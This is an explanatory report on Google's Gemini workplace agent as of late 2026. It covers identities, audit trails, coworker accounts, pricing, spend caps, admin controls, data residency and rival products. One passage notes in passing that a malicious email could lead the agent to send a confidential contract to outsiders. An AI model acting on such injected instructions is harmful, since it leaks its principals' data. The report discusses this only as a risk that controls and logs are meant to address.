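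4. The other system looks up what this ID may do, allows or refuses the request, and records the result.

Someone who steals an ordinary password or an API key (a secret string that one program uses to get into another) can pretend to be its owner, but someone who steals a certificate also needs its private key to do so.

The company can also attach rules to the agent's identity. According to IT Brief Australia, Google ties an agent's permissions to the environment in which it runs and gives it only the access it needs, a principle called least privilege. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes a checkpoint, Agent Gateway, that can block agents from connecting to outside services the company has not approved.

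An audit trail is the stored record of these actions. An entry might show that the contracts agent sent the Lisbon contract to the hotel's address at 14:07. If the attestation worked and nobody has altered the log, the company can be confident that the contracts agent, not the buyer or some other program, sent the file.

The entry does not show whether anyone wanted that version of the file sent. Suppose the lawyer asked the agent to send the hotel the latest contract, and the agent sent the most recent file, an internal copy with the company's highest price in a comment. The entry would correctly identify the agent, and the agent had permission to send the file, but the company would have lost its negotiating position. The entry would look the same if a malicious email had prompted the agent to send the file.

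This gap is wider for agents than for older software. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts agents with API keys and service accounts (accounts for programs), which it describes as deterministic, meaning that the programs behind them do the same thing each time. If a payroll program changed a record, knowing which program did it is nearly enough to explain why. Knowing which agent made a change explains much less, because an agent chooses its own steps.

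To find out why the contracts agent chose the internal copy, the company would need the lawyer's request, the list of files the agent looked at and some record of its plan. Сизов describes a view that lets users follow the agent's reasoning, sub-agents, loaded skills, code and progress. That would help, although a model's written reasoning is not always a complete account of how it reached a decision. The company also has to keep the records long enough, because records deleted after six months can't help in a dispute about a contract from last year.

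### What the agents subdomain tells a recipient

In contracts@agents.company.com, "agents" is a subdomain, a section of the company's domain. Only someone who controls the settings of company.com can create one. A hotel that receives a genuine message from this address can therefore infer that the travel company set up the address and that software probably wrote the message. The hotel could sort such messages into a separate folder, or require its staff to phone the company before acting on any that mention new bank details.

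The word "agents" in an address is a weak sign that the sender is an AI to anyone who hasn't heard of Google's product. Customers of a travel company would reasonably take agents.company.com to be the address of its travel agents, and estate agencies and insurers would have the same problem. A line at the bottom of each message saying that an AI agent wrote it and which employee to contact would be much clearer.

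Many recipients won't see the subdomain, because email apps on phones often display only the sender's name. A fraudster can also register a similar domain, such as agents-company.com, which has no connection to company.com. The visible sender of an email is also easy to forge unless the company has set up the usual checks, which let the receiving mail system confirm that a message came from the domain it names. These checks also work for subdomains.

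The general agent can draft mail that goes out from an employee's own address, so an ordinary address doesn't show that a human wrote the message either. If the hotel treats only messages from the agents subdomain as the work of software, it will miss these drafts.

### What Google left open at launch

Four practical questions about coworker accounts had no clear public answer in October, and they still seem to have none in early December. The tools and controls that Google released in November for agents that use Workspace are relevant to some of these questions but don't settle them. *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (Google Workspace, 2026) announced official MCP servers for connecting agents to Workspace, a command-line tool, standard usage tiers and policies for administrators. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presented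 the servers and Agent Gateway as a way to give companies unified security controls.

Сизов writes as if the Gemini agent always has an account, but Europa Press says it gets one only if somebody sets it up as a team member. It is less clear whether a company can create a lasting AI coworker without an account for a job that involves no email.

**Does a coworker need its own Workspace licence?** Blanco found no prices in Google's announcement. Companies normally pay for Workspace by the user, so if a coworker counts as a user, a company with 300 employees and 30 coworkers would need 10% more licences. Managers could then save money by giving many jobs to one agent, but that agent would have access to more files and more people's information.

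Administrators can already switch off single services for staff, for instance by giving seasonal workers email but no Drive. The same control would let the travel company give its contracts agent Drive storage and a calendar but no mailbox. Google's help page describes a different control, a list where administrators can set each agent's access to Workspace data. They must have the security administrator privilege and add each agent by hand, using its ID. Agents not on the list follow the general policy for the company's edition of Gemini Enterprise, so leaving an agent off does not necessarily block it.

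**Can coworkers exchange mail with outsiders?** The contracts agent would be much more useful if it could write to hotels, but its mistakes would then reach people outside the company. Google may follow its plan for an earlier product, Workspace Studio, in which employees build their own agents. In December 2025, Google Workspace (2025) said these agents would be able to send mail beyond a company's primary domain in the coming weeks, subject to the company's lists of trusted outside domains. If Google does the same for coworkers, the travel company could allow mail to its regular hotels and block the rest.

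Google is also cautious about letting other companies' agents send mail. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) explains that from 1 February 2027 any tool driven by an AI agent must use Google's own servers to reach Workspace. The generally available Gmail server can search mail, read threads, add labels and create drafts, but Google reserves sending, replying and forwarding for partners. The requirement to use Google's servers is part of the terms for outside developers, so it probably does not limit Google's own coworker agents.

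Even if coworkers can send mail, somebody may still have to approve it. Gemini's existing preview works because the user who asked for the email is looking at the screen. When a hotel writes to the contracts agent on a Saturday, no user has asked for the reply, and Google would have to decide whether it waits for the lawyer, goes to whichever of the three is online, or is sent without approval.

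## How does a company get, control and pay for the agent?

Judging by Google's update lists, the Gemini agent was most likely still in private preview at the end of November 2026 and unavailable to other companies. Google had reportedly told industry analysts to expect a general release around the end of October or early November. But Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* (2026) have no entry for the agent between 9 September and 22 October, and Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the same notes, has none between 3 and 20 November. A release between 23 October and 2 November would probably have appeared in Google's weekly Workspace news, since the agent works inside Gmail and Docs. Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects that news, lists no release of the agent in the recaps from 30 October to 27 November.

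Ordinary Gemini Enterprise customers have received several parts of the October announcement, but not the agent. Argon arrived in the app on 13 October, and two Claude models followed on 15 October. According to *Google lance l’agent Gemini, un agent unique pour tout le travail* (Fernandez, 2026), skills began to reach Workspace on 5 October. Google was still rolling them out in mid-November. A company waiting for the agent could write its skill for project updates now and test it in the app. Google says the agent uses the same skills everywhere, so this work should carry over.

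Customers may have to ask Google for access to the agent even if it is "generally available". In June, Google announced skills in Gemini Enterprise as generally available "with allowlist", so customers had to ask their Google account manager for access. Under the first instructions in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise* (2026), administrators then had to turn on a setting. Google corrected the instructions three weeks later because the setting was not yet available.

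### Licences and quotas

Google reportedly said that Gemini Enterprise customers would pay nothing extra for the agent, including through existing Workspace subscriptions. It left open what coworker agents and long jobs would cost. On 16 October Fernandez, who writes for a French web agency, still listed the price as unknown. Both statements can be true, because customers could pay nothing extra for the agent and still not know how much work their subscription covers.

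Google charges a licence fee per user for Gemini Enterprise editions such as Standard and Plus. The licences come with a usage quota that everyone on the edition shares. Once the quota runs out, users can continue at pay-as-you-go rates if the company has enabled this. Google also offers a Pay-as-you-go edition, which has no licence fee but bills for all usage.

The agent's work is much more likely to use up the shared quota than to be free for licence holders, since every step an agent takes uses Google's computing power. Kelly (2026), in *Google targets AI cost efficiency with new FinOps features for Gemini Enterprise*, reported in August that Google was promoting its new payment options partly as a way to run agents without reaching a quota mid-task. A company could therefore get the Gemini agent at no extra charge but still pay more for using it.

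Google already charges extra for Claude in the Gemini Enterprise app, at pay-as-you-go rates. If the agent follows the same rule, a company will pay separately for every job that the router sends to Claude.

Kelly also describes savings plans, in which a customer commits to a level of spending in return for lower prices. These suit companies with steady or growing use. A company that has never run the agent has no good basis for choosing an amount, so it would be sensible to see a few months of bills first.

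### What a long job could cost

Google charges for model usage by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. It counts both the tokens a model reads (input) and those it writes (output), and prices vary by model.

Long jobs can cost surprisingly much because an agent's model normally reads the whole history of the job again at every step. Suppose a job starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and documents. At each step the model writes 500 tokens, and a tool returns another 500, so the history grows by 1,000 tokens per step. Over *n* steps, the model reads this many tokens in total:

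20,000 × *n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The table uses invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens to show how costs grow. These prices are not estimates of Google's charges.

| Steps in the job | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost at the invented prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 million | 25,000 | $4.70 |
| 100 | 7.0 million | 50,000 | $14.40 |
| 200 | 23.9 million | 100,000 | $48.80 |
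| 400 | 87.8 million | 200,000 | $177.60 |

Doubling a job from 100 steps to 200 more than triples its cost. Nearly all of that cost is for input tokens, even though each output token costs five times as much. The 400-step job would still fit in Argon's context window, which holds 1,048,576 tokens according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), so the window's limit would not prevent a job from becoming expensive.

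Model providers often reduce this cost by charging less for text that a model has read recently, and an agent can reduce it by replacing old steps with a summary. Splitting the work between sub-agents can also help. If two sub-agents did 100 steps each, starting from the same 20,000 tokens, the work would cost $28.80 instead of $48.80. Argon's adjustable thinking levels also affect the cost, because a model that thinks for longer usually writes more tokens.

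If the travel company had 30 coworker agents and each ran one 200-step job every working day, a month with 21 working days would cost $30,744. Most office tasks take far fewer than 200 steps, but a coworker agent that answers a shared mailbox may do many of them.

A customer's costs can also change when Google changes a default. On 26 October, Google made Argon the default model for new experiments in AlphaEvolve, its agent for finding better algorithms, and began charging Argon's token prices for them. Customers who wanted to stay on the smaller Flash model had to name it in their settings. The Gemini agent's router chooses a model for each job, so a change to the router could also raise or lower the bill.

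### Spend caps

In August, Google announced a way to set "hard monthly caps" (quoted by Kelly) on AI spending for each project, a container in Google Cloud that groups software, permissions and costs. When spending reaches the cap, the project's agents pause.

If the travel company puts its 30 coworkers in one project with a cap of $20,000 a month, they would reach the cap during the 14th working day at $1,464 a day. If the contracts agent is one of them, its renewal reminders would stop for the rest of the month unless somebody raised the cap, and the company could miss a deadline and lose far more than the tokens cost. Agents that do urgent work should probably have a separate project with a more generous cap.

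A pause can also waste money. If the cap stops a 200-step job after 150 steps, the company has already spent $29.10. If the agent had to start again, the company would pay for those 150 steps twice. Google's agent platform supports saving progress and continuing later, which would avoid the repeat charge.

Spending may slightly exceed even a hard limit. Since 5 November, customers who buy online have been able to pay with prepaid credits, and Google blocks usage when the credits run out or the project reaches its monthly limit. But Google deducts the credits after usage, so the balance can briefly fall below zero, according to Releasebot.

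Because caps apply to projects, a company could give each department its own project and charge the department for its use. This works well for an agent that only the marketing team uses. But the contracts agent serves a lawyer, a buyer and an accountant, who may belong to three departments. Its audit trail records what the agent did, but to split the bill fairly, the company would also need to know who requested each job and how many tokens the job used. For a small agent, it may be cheaper to let one department pay the whole bill.

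On 22 October, Google added limits for individual users, so that one person can't use up the quota that everyone on an edition shares. Administrators set a multiplier for each edition and location. If it multiplies one licence's share of the quota, as the name suggests, a multiplier of 5 would let a heavy user take five shares. It is unclear whose limit a coworker agent's work would count towards. If the agent counted as one user, a busy one could reach its limit by the middle of the month. If its work counted towards the limit of whoever sent the request, a few long jobs for the contracts agent could use up the buyer's allowance for everything else.

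### What administrators can control

Administrators' settings are split between two consoles. In April, Google (2026) announced a separate section in the Workspace Admin console for managing Gemini Enterprise's access to Workspace data. The Google Cloud console has the settings for models, connectors and spending. One person may manage both consoles at the travel company, but at a bank different teams could manage them, and each team could assume that the other had blocked something.

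Most of the controls below predate the Gemini agent or apply to Gemini Enterprise in general. They very likely cover the agent too, since companies get it through Gemini Enterprise, but Google may add exceptions when it releases the agent.

Since July, a company has been able to restrict which outside data sources anyone may connect and which internet domains those connections may reach. It could allow Jira and Confluence, for example, and block Box. Filters can narrow a connection further. For the version of Jira that companies run on their own servers, an administrator can choose which projects the assistant may use. In a preview, Google Cloud applied this limit to both searches and changes. If the travel company allowed only the booking-site project, the assistant couldn't move a deadline in the office-move project, even if the model misunderstood a request.

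The single Microsoft 365 connector released on 19 November lets administrators choose which actions to allow, such as sending mail or posting in Teams. Gemini Enterprise then requests only the Microsoft permissions required for those actions. A cautious company could start with reading and searching and allow sending later.

Google also has rules called semantic governance policies, which can block an agent's request to use a tool. Since September, administrators have been able to write a fixed message that users see instead of the reasons for the block. This is useful because the reasons can reveal what the rule protects. For instance, an employee who reads "You can't open the file on the Lisbon dispute" learns that there is a dispute.

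Some controls help when people leave or make mistakes. Administrators can transfer an employee's shared agent to a new owner, but Google Cloud warns that its schedules stay off until the new owner turns them back on. If the same applied to coworker agents, the contracts agent's reminders would stop at every handover. Since 12 November, a skill's owner has also been able to view and restore earlier versions. If somebody put last year's exchange rates into a shared skill, the owner could undo the change, but updates that colleagues had already sent would still contain the wrong figures.

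Settings that look safe individually can cause problems together. Fernandez points out that an agent connected to Gmail, Drive, Salesforce and a database can combine information that no employee normally sees in one place. He advises starting with a narrow task whose results the company can measure and reverse, such as sorting customer requests and drafting replies for approval, instead of asking the agent to "manage support". His agency works on such projects for clients, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but the advice is sensible for a product with so little public testing.

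### Where data goes when a job runs on Claude

Google offers Claude through Model Garden, its catalogue of models from several companies. Claude is off in the Gemini Enterprise app until an administrator turns it on. Users can then select Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, whereas the Gemini agent would choose a model automatically.

The clearest public terms cover Google's programming tools, which got the same two models on 8 October. Administrators accept Anthropic's models in Google's console and don't need an account with Anthropic. Usage appears on the company's Google Cloud bill and counts towards the project's spend cap. Before it can turn Claude on, the company must also enable paid usage above its quota. A company that has left this off to avoid extra charges would lose that protection unless it set a cap.

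Claude is available in a "global" location and in large US and EU regions, in both the app and the programming tools. For Argon, Google Cloud specifically promises to support both data residency (keeping stored data in a region) and processing by the model in the US and EU. Its entries for Claude list locations but don't make the same promise about storage. A company with strict rules about data storage should get that promise in its contract before it turns Claude on.

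Companies that must keep data within one country have fewer models to choose from. Google made Flash available in the United Kingdom on 14 October, with data stored and processed there, but listed neither Argon nor Claude for that region. If the Gemini agent follows the same limits, a British law firm that must keep its data in the country could use only Flash, the small model, even for jobs too hard for it.

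Since 6 November, Google has blocked administrators from turning on a Gemini model that would send work to the global location if their company's policy doesn't allow processing there. Google described this block for Gemini models, so it may not cover Claude.

This leaves unclear how long anyone keeps the text of a job that runs on Claude, and whether Anthropic's staff can ever see it. Until a company has a written answer for the Gemini agent, the simplest precaution is to leave Claude off for confidential work.

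### Google's rules for agents that use Workspace

On 24 November, Google presented a set of tools for companies that want AI agents to work with Gmail, Drive and other Workspace data. Thota and Calder described three parts:

- Official Workspace servers for MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. An agent asks the server to find a file or create a draft, and the server does this in Workspace and returns the result.
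- A command-line tool, with which a person or an agent can use Workspace by typing commands.
- Agent Gateway, Google's checkpoint for agents' connections.

The first two were not entirely new in November. Google had opened its Workspace MCP server to developers as a public preview on 1 May, as Google's *New* (2026) records. The command-line tool appeared in March. heise online's *Control Gmail, Docs and Calendar via Terminal* describes it as free, open-source software with more than 40 ready-made skills for jobs such as sorting email and preparing meetings. In November, Google made the servers and the tool generally available. (The tool is separate from the Gemini agent, which programmers can also use from the command line.)

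An administrator can use Agent Gateway to allow or deny connections to particular agents and MCP servers. A preview feature, available since the end of September, also traces a request from an agent through the gateway to the service it reaches. If a hotel's agent received a contract it should not have, the trace could help the travel company find which of its own agents sent it.

Google also introduced standard usage tiers and new terms called the Workspace AI Tools Addendum. It plans to let developers pay for usage above the standard daily limit and has promised 90 days' notice. An outside agent that makes many requests to Workspace could therefore become more expensive. Google's policy forbids developers to request data their application doesn't need, whether they reach Workspace through MCP servers or older methods. This gives customers some protection, but they can't easily check whether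 a developer complies.

From 1 February 2027, outside agents must use Google's own servers. Gerke reports the same date in *Google zieht die Zügel an*. Suppose the travel company uses a small supplier's agent that reads invoices in Gmail and replies when a figure is missing. If the agent connects to Gmail directly, the supplier has to rebuild that connection before February. Afterwards the agent could read the invoice and draft a reply, but an employee would have to click send unless Google accepted the supplier as a partner for sending mail. A company with several such agents should ask each supplier about this by the end of January.

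The rule makes agents easier to supervise because their requests go through servers that Google controls. It also gives Google power over its competitors, which will depend on those servers for access to Workspace, whereas the Gemini agent works inside it.

Google did not mention the Gemini agent in its November summary of these changes, so part of the following table is inference.

| Control or rule | Outside agents | Gemini agent |
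|---|---|---|
| Workspace MCP servers | Required for AI-driven tools from 1 February 2027 | Probably not required, since it is Google's own product |
| Workspace command-line tool | Can use it | No announced role |
| Usage tiers and AI Tools Addendum | Apply to developers | Probably don't apply |
| Agent Gateway | Applies where the company routes traffic through it | Probably covers links to outside agents and MCP servers |
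| Gemini Enterprise settings for models and data sources | Apply only to agents connected to Gemini Enterprise | Very likely apply |
| Gemini Enterprise spend caps | Apply only to usage charged to the project | Very likely apply |

### The finance and legal versions

Many of the data sources that Kurian announced for financial services and law are already available in Gemini Enterprise. On 20 November, Google made dozens of connectors generally available, according to Releasebot. For finance, they include FactSet, Moody's, MSCI and S&P Global, which sell market data, credit ratings and similar information. For law, they include iManage and NetDocuments, where law firms store documents, and Relativity, which lawyers use to search through large amounts of evidence. Google has not limited these connectors to the two industries, so the travel company's lawyer could also use NetDocuments.

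Some connectors can take action. One from the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet, available since September, can check a new supplier against sanctions lists, start a screening and change the supplier's record. Before the travel company signs with a new hotel group, an employee could ask for this check in plain language. But a match on a common name may well be a mistake, so somebody should look at the evidence before the company rejects the hotel group.

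A skill would give the agent a method for the task. A legal skill could list the clauses that every hotel contract must contain and the changes the company accepts, and include an instruction to send anything else to the lawyer. A finance skill could specify which exchange rate to use and how to present a loss. Google can supply a general version, but the most important rules are often specific to one company, whose staff would have to add them.

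These data sources also have their own contracts. Google describes one of the S&P Global connectors as a way to ask about data the customer's S&P account entitles it to see, so Gemini Enterprise does not include the data. Data companies commonly license their products for a set number of named users. If five analysts have licences and a coworker agent passes the figures to anyone who emails it, the company may break its agreement with the data supplier even if every setting in Google's console is correct.

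## How does it relate to Google's other Gemini agents?

Before Google announced its workplace Gemini agent in October 2026, it had used the name Gemini Agent, with a capital A, for another product. It introduced that product in late 2025 as a Gemini app feature for subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a premium plan for personal accounts. In May 2026 it announced Gemini Spark, an agent for personal accounts, which the technology blog Jetstream (2026) describes as an evolution of the Ultra feature.

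The intended customer is a better clue to which product an article is about than the capital letter, because LeMagIT and other publications also capitalise the name of the October product. An article that mentions an Ultra subscription is about the older feature or Spark, while one that mentions a private preview or company email addresses is about the October agent.

Google has also used the name "Gemini Enterprise" for two different products. In February 2024, it gave the name to a Workspace add-on that helped people write and organise material and translated captions in video calls (Google, 2024). "Gemini Enterprise" in a 2024 contract means that add-on, not the product through which Google now offers the agent.

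Companies can also build their own agents with Google's tools and decide what those agents do. Employees may well call such an agent "the Gemini agent", since it may use a Gemini model and appear in the Gemini Enterprise app.

| Product | Intended user | Account it acts through | Where it runs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini agent (October 2026) | Employees | Presumably the employee's; a coworker agent has its own | Google's cloud | Most likely still in private preview |
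| Gemini Agent (late 2025) | Google AI Ultra subscribers | The user's | The Gemini app | Succeeded by Spark |
| Gemini Spark | People with personal accounts | The user's | Google's cloud; can also use files on a Mac | Available in many countries, with some features free in six |
| Gemini Spark for companies | Employees | Probably the employee's | Google's cloud | Announced in May; availability unclear |
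| Agents built without code | Employees | Probably that of an employee | Gemini Enterprise or Workspace | Available in Workspace; Gemini Enterprise's builder was in preview in April |
| Agents built by developers | A company's staff or customers | The agent's own identity or a user's account | Usually Google's cloud | Available |

If an employee of the travel company confuses these products and gives a hotel contract to Spark on a personal account, the company's controls and logs don't cover what happens to the contract.

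### From Agentspace to Gemini Enterprise

Google's agents for companies go back to Agentspace, which it introduced at the end of 2024 to let employees search their company's data and use AI agents. Google Cloud's *Google Agentspace release notes* show that by February 2025 employees could open NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about a chosen set of documents, inside Agentspace. They could add some search results, such as Docs and Sheets, to a notebook. These tools helped employees find and understand information, but employees still had to do most of the work that followed.

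In October 2025 Google launched the current Gemini Enterprise, which absorbed Agentspace. According to *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026), a recap by the software vendor CallSphere, Agentspace still worked as a feature inside Gemini Enterprise in April 2026, and Google's account teams were moving customers off separate Agentspace contracts.

Google expanded Gemini Enterprise at Cloud Next in April 2026. *The new Gemini Enterprise* (Delahunty and Gerstenhaber, 2026) describes it as a platform for developers and an app for everyone else. Developers build, run and test agents on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the successor to Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for building software with AI models. Google built the app on the same platform, so an agent made by a developer can appear in the app under the same security rules as one made by an accountant. TechTarget's *Gemini Enterprise Agent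 Platform adds 'connective tissue' to Vertex AI* describes the April changes as a move from AI assistants to coordinating many agents.

*Gemini Enterprise for the agentic task force* (Gholami, 2026) presented new features of the app that Google planned to release over the following months. One was Agent Designer, in which an employee describes a process in words or lays it out as a flowchart. The process can combine fixed rules, steps that a model handles, and points where a person must approve the result. At the travel company, an agent could start whenever a hotel invoice arrived. A model would read the amount, and a fixed rule would send the invoice to the accountant if that amount was above €5,000. The model could not skip this rule, though it could misread the amount.

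Long-running agents were meant for larger jobs, such as matching a company's payments against its accounts. They could work for hours or days in isolated cloud environments. Kurian (2026) said in *Welcome to Google Cloud Next '26* that they could also write code to make their own tools. The Inbox sorted their messages under "Needs your input," "Errors," and "Completed," so an employee with several agents could see which were waiting for an answer. The app also gained skills and shared Projects, in which Google limited the agent's memory to the files and conversations the team added.

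Workspace had its own agent builder, Workspace Studio. The Next Web gives the example of an employee who types "every Friday, ping me to update my tracker" and gets a working automation. Studio suits small, regular jobs, although it can also connect to Salesforce and other outside services.

Workspace Intelligence, which Google announced on the same day as the new Gemini Enterprise, supplies information about how a company's people, projects and files are connected. It is not an agent itself, but features that take actions use it. Kim (2026), in *10 more announcements from Google Workspace at Cloud Next ‘26*, described it as providing "unified, real-time understanding to power agentic work". Talbott mentions one such feature, Ask Gemini in Chat, which lets an employee gather information from across Workspace and schedule a meeting or draft a brief without leaving the chat window.

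### Gemini Spark and the consumer line

Google presented Spark on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), the text of the chief executive's keynote, describes Spark as a personal agent that works around the clock on virtual machines in Google Cloud, so it keeps running when the user closes their laptop. A virtual machine is a computer created in software that shares physical hardware with others. Spark used Gemini 3.5 models and the harness from Antigravity, Google's tool for building software with agents. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and carries out its requests.

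Testers got Spark in the week of the announcement, and US subscribers to Ultra were next. Techlicious reported that the required plan cost $100 a month and that Spark would ask permission before spending money or sending an email. On 30 June, Google added Spark to the Gemini app for Mac, where it could organise folders and build documents from local files.

Google extended Gemini Spark on 14 July to Ultra subscribers wherever the Gemini app was available, except in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria, according to its *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). Two days later it began offering Spark to US subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan. On 17 November Google made Tasks in Gemini, which people use to give Spark multi-step jobs, free in six countries. Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026) also lists payment through Google Pay, phone calls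 to businesses, and assigning tasks by text message or email.

Emailing Spark a task is different from emailing a coworker agent. Spark works for one person and acts in that person's accounts, so email is just another way to give it instructions.

Google also planned a version of Spark for companies. On the day of Pichai's keynote, Kurian (2026) said in *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O* that it would come to the Gemini Enterprise app "soon" and to Workspace business customers as a preview. It would work across Workspace, a company's existing connectors and the open web, learn the employee's preferences, and ask for approval before risky actions such as sending email.

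Spark's later history is hard to establish. Workalizer's *Navigating Gemini Spark with Google Workspace*, an undated post on a vendor's blog, cites a Google support forum thread about Spark being greyed out for business accounts even though Gemini was on. This may only reflect a delay in the rollout, and it isn't evidence about the separate Gemini Enterprise app.

Google's agents for companies and for consumers both use Gemini models and Google's cloud computers, connect to outside tools through MCP, and let users teach them new skills. The main difference is who has authority over the agent. A person who asks Spark to book a table usually owns the calendar it reads and bears the consequences of any mistake. At a company, the employee who gives the agent a job may own neither the data nor the budget, so the company needs administrators, shared rules and logs.

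### What was new in October?

Google had already announced most of the October agent's abilities, though often in separate products. The table compares the two.

| Part of the October agent | What Google had announced earlier | What changed in October |
|---|---|---|
| Work lasting hours or days | Long-running agents (April) and Spark (May) | One general agent offers this across all its channels |
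| Writing and running code | Long-running agents could do both | It is a standard ability of the general agent |
| Sub-agents | Developers could build networks of them | The agent starts them itself |
| Skills | Available in the Gemini Enterprise app | The same skills work inside Workspace |
| Memory | Personal memory in the app and team memory in Projects | One memory follows the employee across channels |
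| Other companies' models | Developers could use Claude on the platform | The agent picks a model for each job |
| Separate identity | A unique cryptographic ID for each agent | A coworker agent also gets a Workspace account |

The coworker's account is the clearest addition. In April, an agent could have a traceable ID, but that ID was for security software, and colleagues could not email the agent or invite it to a meeting.

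The general agent is less of a departure, because Kurian's May description of Spark for companies already covered a personal agent that would work in the background, use the company's connectors and learn how an employee likes to work. In one of his examples, a product launch was delayed, and Spark would suggest changes to the code, create a Jira ticket, recalculate the timeline, update the team's files and draft an email to the people affected. This is similar to the booking-site job that an employee could give the Gemini agent.

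The October agent appears in more places, such as Slack and the command line, and offers a choice of models. But an employee who had used Spark for companies would probably find it familiar.

### Did the launch replace anything?

Kurian did not present any of the October announcements as a replacement for an existing product, and Google has continued to update its older products. Spark gained its free tasks almost six weeks after the launch. On 23 November, Google Cloud added a newer model to CodeMender, an Agent Platform tool that finds and repairs security flaws in code. The CodeMender update suggests that Google does not want the general agent to take over all specialised work.

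Google Cloud began withdrawing one specialist agent, Idea Generation, from Gemini Enterprise in the week of 14 July, while it was still in public preview. It was a natural one to remove, because a general assistant can brainstorm in response to a plain request and needs no special data or permissions to do so. The removal fits a move towards fewer separate agents, but it is weak evidence of a wider plan because it began nearly three months before the October announcement.

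The Gemini agent is therefore best understood as a new layer over Google's existing tools. The platform still provides the tools to run and control agents, and the travel company could keep an invoice agent it had built in Agent Designer. The general agent might eventually pass jobs to specialized agents like that one through A2A, the standard for communication between agents.

Spark for companies is the product most likely to disappear, because it would do much of the same work as the workplace agent. Google could drop the Spark name for business customers without removing many features.

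The consumer products may also change. Sood wrote at the launch that Google had not said whether people with personal accounts would get the new agent, but Сизов reported that Google would offer it to businesses first and consumers later. The same report quoted Pichai as saying that this order would let Google solve harder problems of security, scale and performance first. Google had released Spark to consumers first, and those in the US received it within weeks of its announcement. If the Gemini agent reaches consumers, Google will have two very similar consumer agents and will probably merge them.

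### One agent or many?

In April Google expected its customers to have many agents, but less than six months later it was promoting a single agent for everything. At the time, Delahunty and Gerstenhaber wrote about organisations "building and managing thousands of agents", and Kurian reported that the cruise line Virgin Voyages had more than 1,000 specialised agents and GE Appliances more than 800. ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* describes a demonstration in which the presenter used a data insights agent and a product strategy agent for different parts of one job.

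With a single agent, employees don't have to find the right one, and the agent needs to be given each fact only once. Suppose an employee at the travel company uses separate agents for meetings, budgets and project tasks, and the new booking site's launch moves from January to March. If those agents don't share a memory, the employee has to tell all three. If the employee forgets to tell the budget agent, it may keep the launch costs in January.

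Large numbers of agents also need upkeep. If a company had 1,000 agents and checked each one for an hour every three months, that would take 4,000 hours a year, about the working time of two full-time employees. Replacing the agents with skills would remove duplicates, but the company would still have to keep the skills' instructions up to date.

The controls are a weaker argument for a single general agent than they first appear. Google says the general agent has the same controls wherever employees use it, which is useful. But Gholami had already said in April that the same rules would govern every agent built on the platform and the app, so a company could manage a hundred Google agents from one place. Shared controls are a good reason for a company to keep its agents on one platform, however many it has.

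Separate agents can have narrower permissions than the general agent. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that administrators could use each agent's digital ID to enforce "least privilege access". The travel company's invoice agent might need only the invoices, the list of suppliers and permission to prepare payments. With only those permissions, it could not reveal a salary or cancel a hotel contract if it misunderstood a message. The general agent presumably works with everything the employee can open, which for an accountant includes far more than invoices.

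A company would lose that protection if it turned its invoice agent into a skill for the general agent, because telling the general agent to read only invoices would not block its access to the accountant's other files.

Google's design for the company version of Spark addresses part of this problem. Kurian said each task would run in a new, isolated virtual machine, so data from different sessions could not mix. He also said the agent would never see the user's passwords or other credentials. If the Gemini agent works the same way, a file left over from one job should not turn up in the next. But memory carries information between jobs, so an agent that remembers everything useful can't keep every job fully separate.

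An agent with a narrow job is also easier to test, because people can list the situations it is likely to face, which they can't do for an agent that accepts any objective. In Agent Designer, employees can inspect and test every step of a process before it runs. Developers can use a simulation tool to test an agent on thousands of invented conversations. For an invoice agent, these could include a missing amount, a duplicate invoice and a supplier with new bank details.

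An agent with more tools is harder to test because it can combine them in more ways. With *n* tools, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Four tools make 6 pairs, which a tester could check in an afternoon, but 30 tools make 435. A long job may also use a dozen tools in an order nobody expected. Most combinations will be harmless, but the tester doesn't know in advance which ones are.

Changes to a general agent also affect more work at once. If a new model is worse at reading tables, every employee who uses the agent for budgets may get worse results on the same day. A company with separate agents could try the model on one of them first, if it controls which model each agent uses.

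Google's product is a compromise between the two approaches. Employees all use the same kind of general agent, but coworker agents have separate permissions and storage for standing roles. If the travel company creates 30 coworkers, it will again have 30 agents to test and maintain, even though Google calls the whole product a single agent.

The general agent makes most sense for varied work that an employee can check. The booking-site update, for example, requires combining information from four systems, and the employee reads the page before the manager does. A separate agent with fixed steps is better for paying hotel invoices, because the job hardly changes and a wrong payment is difficult to recover. Kurian made a similar distinction in April, when he said that agents can follow "well-specified paths every time" for critical work such as compliance.

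## How does it compare with rival workplace agents?

Within two weeks in autumn 2026, three large companies announced agents that keep working while the user is away. Microsoft presented Autopilot on 25 September as part of a new version of Copilot, its AI product for office work. OpenAI launched its dots on 29 September, and Google announced the Gemini agent on 8 October. Anthropic and the business-software company Salesforce already sold agents for office work.

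The table compares the five agents. Its entries for Anthropic's Claude Cowork describe the product soon after its launch in January 2026, and Anthropic has probably extended it since.

| | Gemini agent | Microsoft Autopilot | OpenAI dots | Claude Cowork | Salesforce Agentforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity it uses | Presumably the employee's; a coworker agent has its own | Its own | Mainly the user's | The user's | The employee's or its own, depending on the agent |
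| Own mailbox | Coworker agents only | Yes | Planned | No | Can answer mail sent to a support address |
| Unattended work | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Around the clock | While the user's computer was on | Answers requests day and night |
| Models | Gemini and Claude | Probably OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as in Copilot | GPT-6 Astra at launch | Claude | Several companies' |
| Office suites | Workspace and Microsoft 365 | Microsoft 365 | Connects to over 4,000 apps | Both, through connectors | Mainly Salesforce and Slack |
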